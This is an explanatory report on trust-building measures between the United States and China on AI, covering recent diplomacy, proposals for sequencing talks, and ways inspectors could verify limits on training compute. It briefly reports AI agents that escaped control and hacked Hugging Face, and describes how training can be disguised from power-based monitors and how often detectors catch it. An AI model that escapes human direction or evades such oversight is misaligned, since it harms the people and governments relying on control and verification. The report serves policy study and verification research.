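# Trust-building steps between rival states on AI, and whether they can be ordered into preconditions for an agreement

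## What trust-building measures are, and where US–China talks on AI stand

A confidence-building measure is a limited step that makes rival states less likely to misread each other, without limiting their main capabilities. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Diplomats developed these measures during the Cold War for armies, navies and missiles. Since about 2021 researchers, and more recently governments, have been trying to adapt them to artificial intelligence. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). The two countries have no binding agreement on AI. As of early December 2026 they have an official dialogue, a promise to set up a line for AI incidents, and two statements about keeping people in charge of military decisions. So far, the only source for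 the second statement is one American official's account.

Both governments worry about misreading incidents involving AI. In one recent case, AI agents got out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, blamed OpenAI's management, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Hugging Face is an American company, but if the same agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

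### Five kinds of measure

Sorted by what they ask of a state, the measures fall into five kinds:

- *Communication* gives officials a quick way to reach each other. The AI example is the incident channel, the line that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up.
- *Notification* adds a duty to use the line. One government undertakes to tell the other promptly about a serious AI failure, a misuse, or a loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop.
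- *Transparency* covers standing facts instead of events: where the largest data centers are, say, or how a developer tests a model before release.
- *Restraint in conduct* is a promise about how a state will use what it already has. A promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people belongs here, since it removes no warhead and no AI model.
- *Trial verification* is a rehearsal. The two sides pick one claim, for example that a certain group of chips ran no training above a compute threshold (a limit set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and try out a way of checking it at a single site.

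The list runs roughly from the least demanding measures to the most demanding. A phone line requires almost nothing of either state, while a foreign inspector in a data center may learn commercial and military secrets. The order is inexact because a promise of restraint that nobody can check is also easy to make.

A confidence-building measure can be a formal, signed agreement. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, governed how warships behaved near each other but did not limit the size of either fleet. A binding agreement on AI, as the term is used here, would oblige states to limit what they build or deploy. If Beijing ignores a call on a hotline, Washington loses little and learns something about Beijing. But if one side secretly trains a model past an agreed cap, the side that complies may fall behind for years. Each side will therefore want a way to check compliance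 before it signs a binding agreement, while a hotline requires much less checking.

Arguments about which step should come first tend to confuse two things that need separate names. The first is a precondition, which is something one side says must be in place before it will negotiate, sign or carry out an agreement. In July 2024, for example, China's foreign ministry suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales did not prevent experts from discussing warheads, and China could drop the condition because it had set it.

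A dependency is a step that cannot work until another step is complete, whatever the politics. Engineers could install a line for AI incidents in a week, but the officer who picks up the phone cannot do much with a warning of "serious loss of control" if the two governments mean different things by the words. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, made this point in the autumn of 2026: without a common definition of major risk, the commentary argued, later coordination is out of the question. (Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.)

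One way to tell preconditions from dependencies is to imagine that both leaders suddenly became entirely willing to reach an agreement. Only the dependencies would remain. Governments have a motive to present a demand as a technical necessity, so each claim that a step "must" come first should be checked separately.

Diplomats also number talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments, and their agreements can commit a state. Track 1.5 brings together officials and outside experts. The officials usually speak only for themselves, so they can try out an idea without presenting it as their government's position. Track 2 includes only people outside government, such as scholars, retired officers and company scientists. They can speak freely, but they cannot promise anything on a state's behalf. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing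 began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, about five years before officials of the two governments first met on AI.

### How the idea reached AI

Military analysts brought the idea of confidence-building measures to AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the case in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They defined these measures broadly, as actions that states take alone, in pairs or in groups to build trust and prevent accidental war, mostly through transparency, notification and monitoring.

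Horowitz and Scharre argued that software is harder to count than ships, so as more of a military's strength moves into code, its rivals may find it harder to judge that strength and may miscalculate. They allowed that AI used for intelligence could have the opposite effect and make military power easier to see. A military that fears its rival will field an AI system first may also cut its own testing short, and if both do so, both end up with unsafe systems. A machine on patrol in disputed waters also cannot follow an instruction that any captain understands, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war."

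Horowitz and Scharre called trust-building measures no panacea. They noted that governments around 1900 foresaw the dangers of air-delivered weapons and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not fit the weapons once they matured. That history is as much a reason to keep the first steps modest as to take them early. The paper's details are now dated. It describes military spending on AI as relatively modest, and it takes its examples of machine skill from poker, Go and video games.

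The idea then moved from armies to companies. In January 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, lists six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models and systems, marks that show where content came from, joint exercises to find a system's weaknesses, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. A company could take several of these steps without asking any government. When the workshop met, the US and Chinese governments had not yet held official talks on AI.

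### From Geneva to the Washington summit

That first round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to it the previous November. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. Each side published its own account, and there was no joint text. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI sector. No second round took place before Biden left office.

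The more lasting result of that period came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments included the commitment in their own published accounts, so neither can easily deny it. It is a narrow promise of restraint in conduct. It has no legal force and no means of verification, and it covers the decision but not the software that may supply warnings and options to the person deciding.

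The two governments took up AI again during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but only China announced it. On May 19 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. By July the United States was also preparing for talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they would take place before Xi's visit in September and would be the first on AI under the Trump administration.

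Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held those talks in New York on Sunday, September 20. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called them successful and said they had focused on trade and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the Chinese description, "candid, in-depth and constructive", and places the AI discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues.

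Security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. In 2026 the people who bargain over tariffs also discuss runaway AI, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. 信報 reported that Bessent hoped to begin work on protocols for the main shared risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors.

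Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, put this into official text. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents, but their texts differ on the subject and on the timing of the next exchange. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the subject is "super intelligence", or SI, and the next exchange "will occur by November 2026." In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the subject is AI and the exchange "will occur in November 2026." ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages one after the other.

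The difference over the name is mostly trivial, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every sort. But the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and nothing in the Chinese text indicates such an agreement. If the two governments' accounts differ even on what they agreed to call the technology, their accounts of more important matters are worth comparing too. The difference between "by" and "in" matters more in practice, because a meeting at any time before December would satisfy the American version.

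The dialogue and the channel are both communication measures, and neither text obliges anyone to report anything. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The Chinese text includes another communication measure, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible."

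The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

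### Shenzhen and the statement on military decisions

On November 10, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," which is close to a textbook definition of a confidence-building measure. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. An exchange on testing would have been a first official step in transparency. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the Reuters account of his remarks.

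The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a principle for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him stating the principle three times, each time with a different scope. He said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes," that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions," and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

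These are different commitments. A drone that picks its own target during a battle is making a military decision, so the first version would cover it, but the other two might not if a human commander ordered the battle. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean approving each strike, watching a screen with the power to interrupt, or having written the orders a week earlier.

There is no counterpart to this on the Chinese side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) paraphrases Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) always remains under human control." That is a general principle, and it mentions neither armed forces nor an agreement. The longer Chinese-language account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence and doesn't mention military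 decisions either. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence", so Trump was still the only one using the supposedly common term.

The statement of November 2026 is broader than the one of November 2024 but less well documented. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons appears in both governments' official accounts, while the 2026 principle on military AI comes from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The principle may well reflect something Xi said or accepted in the room, and the Chinese accounts don't contradict it. But they contain no instruction for Chinese officers to follow, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened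 China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue round due in November took place. It seems to have been planned alongside the leaders' meeting. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication during incidents, and on November 10 he still described Shenzhen as where the dialogue would advance. But Xinhua recorded no session there, and Reuters mentioned none in its report of Bessent's interview. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, still listed the next round as due that month.

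Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the promised exchange, which the American wording would allow, or the round may have been delayed. A date, a list of participants or a published result from either government would show which happened. The status of the incident channel is also unclear. Both governments have agreed to set it up, but by the time of the Shenzhen meeting neither had announced that it was working.

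Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit at the Trump National Doral golf club in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects them to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that they extended by two months in September. The report does not list AI among the expected topics. AI is most likely to be covered in the "action plan" for relations that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, but Xinhua gave neither the plan's contents nor a date for it.

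## The case for starting with small steps

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are close to what several analysts had recommended over the previous months. These analysts wanted the two countries to begin with low-stakes exchanges between experts and leave limits on AI for later.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, sets out the plan in detail. Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. The first agenda would cover only AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks, AI that helps them make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. For each risk,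 officials would explain how they test a model before release and what they do about the dangers they find.

MacCarthy and Schonander also leave several topics off the agenda. The experts would not discuss export controls or Chinese access to American models, and the Americans would not press China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Talks about red lines (things both states agree AI must not do) or restrictions on releasing models could come later, once the exchanges had slowly rebuilt "a minimum level of trust." They therefore reject two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

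MacCarthy and Schonander's model for success is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their reading, each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The example shows that such understandings are easy to reach but require little of either state, since each promised only what it already meant to do.

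One good reason to start with small steps is that neither government seems ready to sign anything stronger. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) judges that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. If so, trying to negotiate them would delay exchanges that both sides might accept today.

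The second reason is technical. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting with how to test models for extreme risks, because the tests in both countries are new, difficult and mostly unstandardized. A promise not to release any model that could help someone make a pathogen means little until the two governments agree on how to test for that ability. This is a real dependency, but it is narrower than MacCarthy and Schonander's because it requires only a shared test, which two states could develop without trusting each other at all. It also doesn't apply to limits on things that governments can already count, such as chips.

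Even an exchange about testing can reveal too much. Singer would not let either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to judge each technique separately. Where the risk seems too high, Sheehan would have them discuss their general approach to testing without the details.

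### Do small steps create trust or work without it?

Trust is where the advocates of small steps part ways. For MacCarthy and Schonander it is a product of the exchanges, and red lines have to wait until there is enough of it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, thinks the first steps don't need much trust at all. In a written interview before the May summit, Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, discussed three of them:

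- nonbinding safety guidelines for the most capable models, so that criminals cannot simply switch to whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions;
- limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people used and the kinds of groups behind them;
- an emergency hotline for AI incidents.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) endorsed much the same list and called for government technical experts to conduct the talks.

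Chan argues that terrorists and criminals could use AI against either country, so each gains from cooperation without having to think well of the other. This reasoning works best for the second item. If Beijing passes on a prompt that a criminal group used to get help with malware, American engineers can test it on their own models. The hotline is a harder case, because the other side may have no quick way to check a caller's claim that an AI agent escaped by accident and that nobody ordered the attack.

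Sheehan also thinks trust is unnecessary, but for a different reason. Leaders who have no information about a rival's testing or safeguards "will understandably assume the worst", that the rival has given up on safety in order to win. Even if that belief is false, it gives them a reason to cut corners on safety themselves. Sheehan therefore wants talks that show each government what the other is doing, while both act on safety for their own security. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel" and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

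Sheehan argues that talks can be informative even when neither side believes the other, because expertise is hard to fake. American officials cannot take it on faith that China is testing for a given danger, but over a long technical conversation they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about it. They become more confident that the Chinese side understands the danger, but learn little about China's intentions.

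The argument has a gap, because a clearer view of a rival calms a race only if each side has some real safety work to show. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, shares Sheehan's view that trust is unrealistic but visibility is achievable. But the column also cites a finding by Concordia AI, a research group, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. An American official who learned this might well want to speed up.

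Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University comes closer to saying that some trust must exist beforehand. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism, but expects progress in official talks to depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". According to a more pessimistic commentary in China-US Focus, the two countries already share many worries about AI but don't trust each other to act with restraint.

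If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, years of technical meetings may have to come before any talk of red lines. If Sheehan is right, the meetings are worth holding even if they never lead to a treaty, and nobody should count on them to produce one. MacCarthy and Schonander do not say how anyone would recognize the minimum level of trust. Until someone defines it, either government can say that trust is still too low, so in practice the minimum works as a precondition.

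### Choosing the first topics

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between the two countries in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. These included regulations, standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two researchers independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

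| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
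| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The countries agree more about what could go wrong than about what to do. A verified limit would rely on disclosure and controls on computing power, which are both in the bottom row. The documents concern domestic rules, so they do not show what either state would accept from the other, but they give diplomats little to build on in these two areas.

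States can also agree on a topic but understand it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents focus on how much a model adds to someone's ability to build a chemical or biological weapon. A leading Chinese benchmark also tested for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a chemical and still fail an American test.

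The study is dated. For the United States, it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. On the Chinese side, the overlap has probably grown, because a framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 explicitly covers weapons-related misuse and loss of control. The researchers also did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had coded the passages, and they caution that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where the two sides share common ground.

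Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled 13 experts. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from Track 2 talks or AI safety work. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other six experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

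When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. A sample of thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts and referrals cannot settle the matter, but it is informative that those who had negotiated with Beijing expected less from it than the others did.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) proposes starting instead with the governance of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the grounds that it is technically verifiable and serves both countries' interests. But China would be quick to suspect that the aim was to hold it back. Xiao suggests that protecting children and managing AI's effects on jobs may be the least sensitive topics. Discussing them would be easy but would do little to prepare officials for a runaway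 agent.

### Sequences that lead to an agreement

Most of these proposals stop at the first step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a path that goes all the way to a treaty and beyond. By superintelligence it means AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, a narrower sense than the White House's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe six stages in an appendix:

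1. *Declarations.* The two leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments start tracking chips and research, make limited declarations of what they find, and begin research on verification.
2. *Secure channels and confidential disclosures.* Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure lines to each other. Once a year, each government tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use, and where its data centers are. Model weights and algorithms stay secret. Each side also gives notice of major training runs and deployments.
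3. *Negotiated limits and trial verification.* The two countries negotiate a ban on training above a compute threshold, along with controls on chips and research. Meanwhile they test ways of checking how chips are being used.
4. *The agreement.* States put the negotiated measures into effect, including inspections.
5. *Work on safe superintelligence.* Researchers and governments use the time they have gained to work on keeping such systems under control, and on dangers such as economic upheaval and extreme concentration of power.
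6. *Use.* The world applies those solutions and introduces superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", so it would be unfair to treat it as a timetable. It still helps show which steps depend on earlier ones and which are placed in order only by habit. Inspectors cannot check how chips are being used until they know where the chips are, so some disclosure has to come before trial verification. A state would also be rash to accept a cap on training before anyone had tested the means of checking it. The pledge on cyberattacks may be desirable, but it would not make chips easier to count.

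The line between the first two stages is especially loose. In another appendix, Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin today, including AI hotlines and sharing the locations of large data centers, both of which the scenario puts in stage two. The United States and China have since agreed on an incident channel without making any declaration about chips.

None of the six stages has a test for when it is complete. Stage three, for example, requires verification trials, but there is no standard for how many sites they should cover or how much cheating they must catch. Two governments could therefore exchange disclosures every year and never agree that they were ready to negotiate.

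Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, forecasts a less linear process that would take at least one to two years. It would have several layers: expert bodies that compare evaluations, diplomatic and security officials who oversee them, and narrow confidence-building measures. Cybersecurity and the misuse of biology would come first. Loss of control and self-improving AI would follow only in the most optimistic case.

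Asia Society treats institutional capacity as the precondition. It argues that in both countries, authority and the ability to test frontier models belong to different people. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no power over releases, and the White House removed its new head in April 2026 after four days in the job. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that does not itself test models. Asia Society warns that without capable agencies on both sides, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process."

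This condition is a prerequisite because two presidents, even if willing, could not compare test results that no agency was able to produce. It is also easier to check than trust is, since an observer can see whether each government has named a body, given it access to frontier models and let it speak for the state. Each government could do these things without the other's permission. Asia Society does not turn them into formal criteria.

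Kimmel's sequence is simpler. Members of a working group on one or two topics would start by sharing information they lose little by sharing, then "ratchet up" to closer technical and political cooperation. Signals from the two leaders would give officials the cover to proceed. Kimmel does not say what result would justify each move to closer cooperation. Bessent was equally open-ended in the November speech that ChinaTechNews reported, when he said the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced.

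### When small steps replace serious ones

Vague stages matter because governments can use talks to avoid decisions. Kimmel reports that one camp in Washington thinks China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks and often benefits when long negotiations preserve the status quo. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to list in a summit document, makes a country look responsible, and can delay binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment, which published Singer's essay, later published a commentary by Jeffrey Prescott with a summary accusing Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at a summit.

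Delay also carries a technical risk. Scher and colleagues warn that as time passes, AI hardware is more likely to spread and the chip supply chain to loosen, which could rule out robust monitoring. If states move through the steps slowly, verification may no longer work by the time they reach the third stage.

Kimmel calls the critics' complaints fair but does not think they make cooperation hopeless. A treaty is unlikely in the near term, so modest talks would not displace one. In the meantime, Washington can keep export controls in economic channels and build its own defenses. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, make the related argument that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and says governments would then have to adapt quickly.

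The reply is convincing for now, because there is no treaty to displace, but it is weaker about the future, when officials who can point to a dialogue may feel less pressure to prepare for anything harder. Working on verification alongside the talks, as happens from the first stage of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's scenario, would reduce that risk. So would setting deadlines that outsiders can check, like the one the two governments set for their November exchange.

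## The case for verified limits that do not depend on trust

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep limits on AI off the agenda until technical exchanges had built some trust. Other researchers think trust matters less than the ability to check compliance. A state that can see what its rival's chips are doing can accept a limit without relying on its rival's word. The tools for checking will take years to build, so work on them should start now.

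Good checks can also make new agreements possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible after new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic deals.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Washington think tank published shortly before the September talks, applies similar reasoning to diplomacy. It argues that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite for serious talks about pacing the frontier", meaning talks about moderating the speed of AI development. Both governments only have to understand how bad a loss of control could be. China's leaders have a selfish reason to listen, since a runaway model from an American company in a hurry could cause chaos in China and threaten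 the Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face hack and then ask outright whether China would consider ways of pacing development. It proposed five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a regular working group on pacing;
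- a declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

That month the two governments agreed on the incident channel and a further exchange, which cover the first item and part of the third.

On September 8, Bessent had dismissed a pause because "the Chinese won't pause." Verification is supposed to answer this objection, but the Center for American Progress proposes no way to check whether China had paused. Its argument supports discussing limits without trust, but whether two distrustful states could also abide by a limit depends on how well the checks work.

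### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Most proposals focus on chips because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that somebody has to make, ship, house and cool. Inspectors would have to find out what the declared chips are doing and confirm there are no large groups of undeclared ones.

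First, each state declares its data centers and the number, type and owner of the AI chips in them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up such a registry in less than a year.

A state might lie, so inspectors compare the list with other evidence. Chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors can use sales records from manufacturers and distributors to estimate how many chips a country has.

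Satellites can pick out the largest sites. A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. Electricity records also help, because a data center uses almost as much power at night as by day. Inspectors then visit the site, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and leave cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips.

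Once they know where the chips are, inspectors have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). In training, the chips pass text forward through the model and then work backward to calculate how to adjust each of its internal settings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference, which needs only the forward pass, on the same amount of text. An operator can spread the energy use out or train less, but cannot train the model without using the extra energy. In large training runs, the chips also stop calculating about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power use dips.

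Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much can be learned about a chip's workload from its power cables. They clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

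The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the short dip in power when a model updates itself raised that figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe.

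A meter on the power supply of a whole data center would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of tests. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked well, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. The data are simulated, and the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

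Slow connections between groups of chips could also make large-scale training impractical, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code. But the slow connections might also block legitimate image and video services, and developers may find ways to train with less communication between chips.

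A more exact check is to repeat some of the work. The operator logs everything the chips do. Inspectors choose entries and rerun the work they describe in a data center that both states trust, which reports only whether the results match. If the confirmed entries account for enough of the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute accounting."

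But repeating a job requires the code and often the model, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order." *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a partial workaround, monitoring the link between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world without a processor that both sides must trust.

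None of this would reveal a site that a state had left off its list. Governments would rely on spies, satellites, interviews and whistleblowers to find it. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers, and any of them might disclose it.

### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, sort these methods into six layers:

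- *Security features in the chips* keep a record of what each chip has done. They could give the most detailed view, but a state would have to trust that its rival's suppliers had not built in a back door.
- *Network taps* are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, though the strongest would require new equipment around the chips.
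- *Analog sensors*, such as power meters, estimate how much work the chips did, which inspectors compare with the operator's log.
- *Whistleblower programs* need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
- *Interviews with staff* are equally simple, and fail if the staff lie well.
- *National intelligence* can work without the other state's permission, but third parties cannot easily confirm what it finds.

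Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built. They would still use several, so that a state that evaded one would probably fail to evade another. The three personnel layers could offer some assurance soon, but states could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers have developed them much further.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long individual tools would take:

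| Tool | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Chip registry, satellite images, counting chips on site | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data center | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor sealed in a case with an existing AI chip | Under 2 years to design and test, plus time to install |
| Locating a chip by how quickly it answers distant servers | 2–4 years |
| Seals and packaging that show tampering | 1–5 years |
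| Strong security built into the AI chip itself | 3–5 years |

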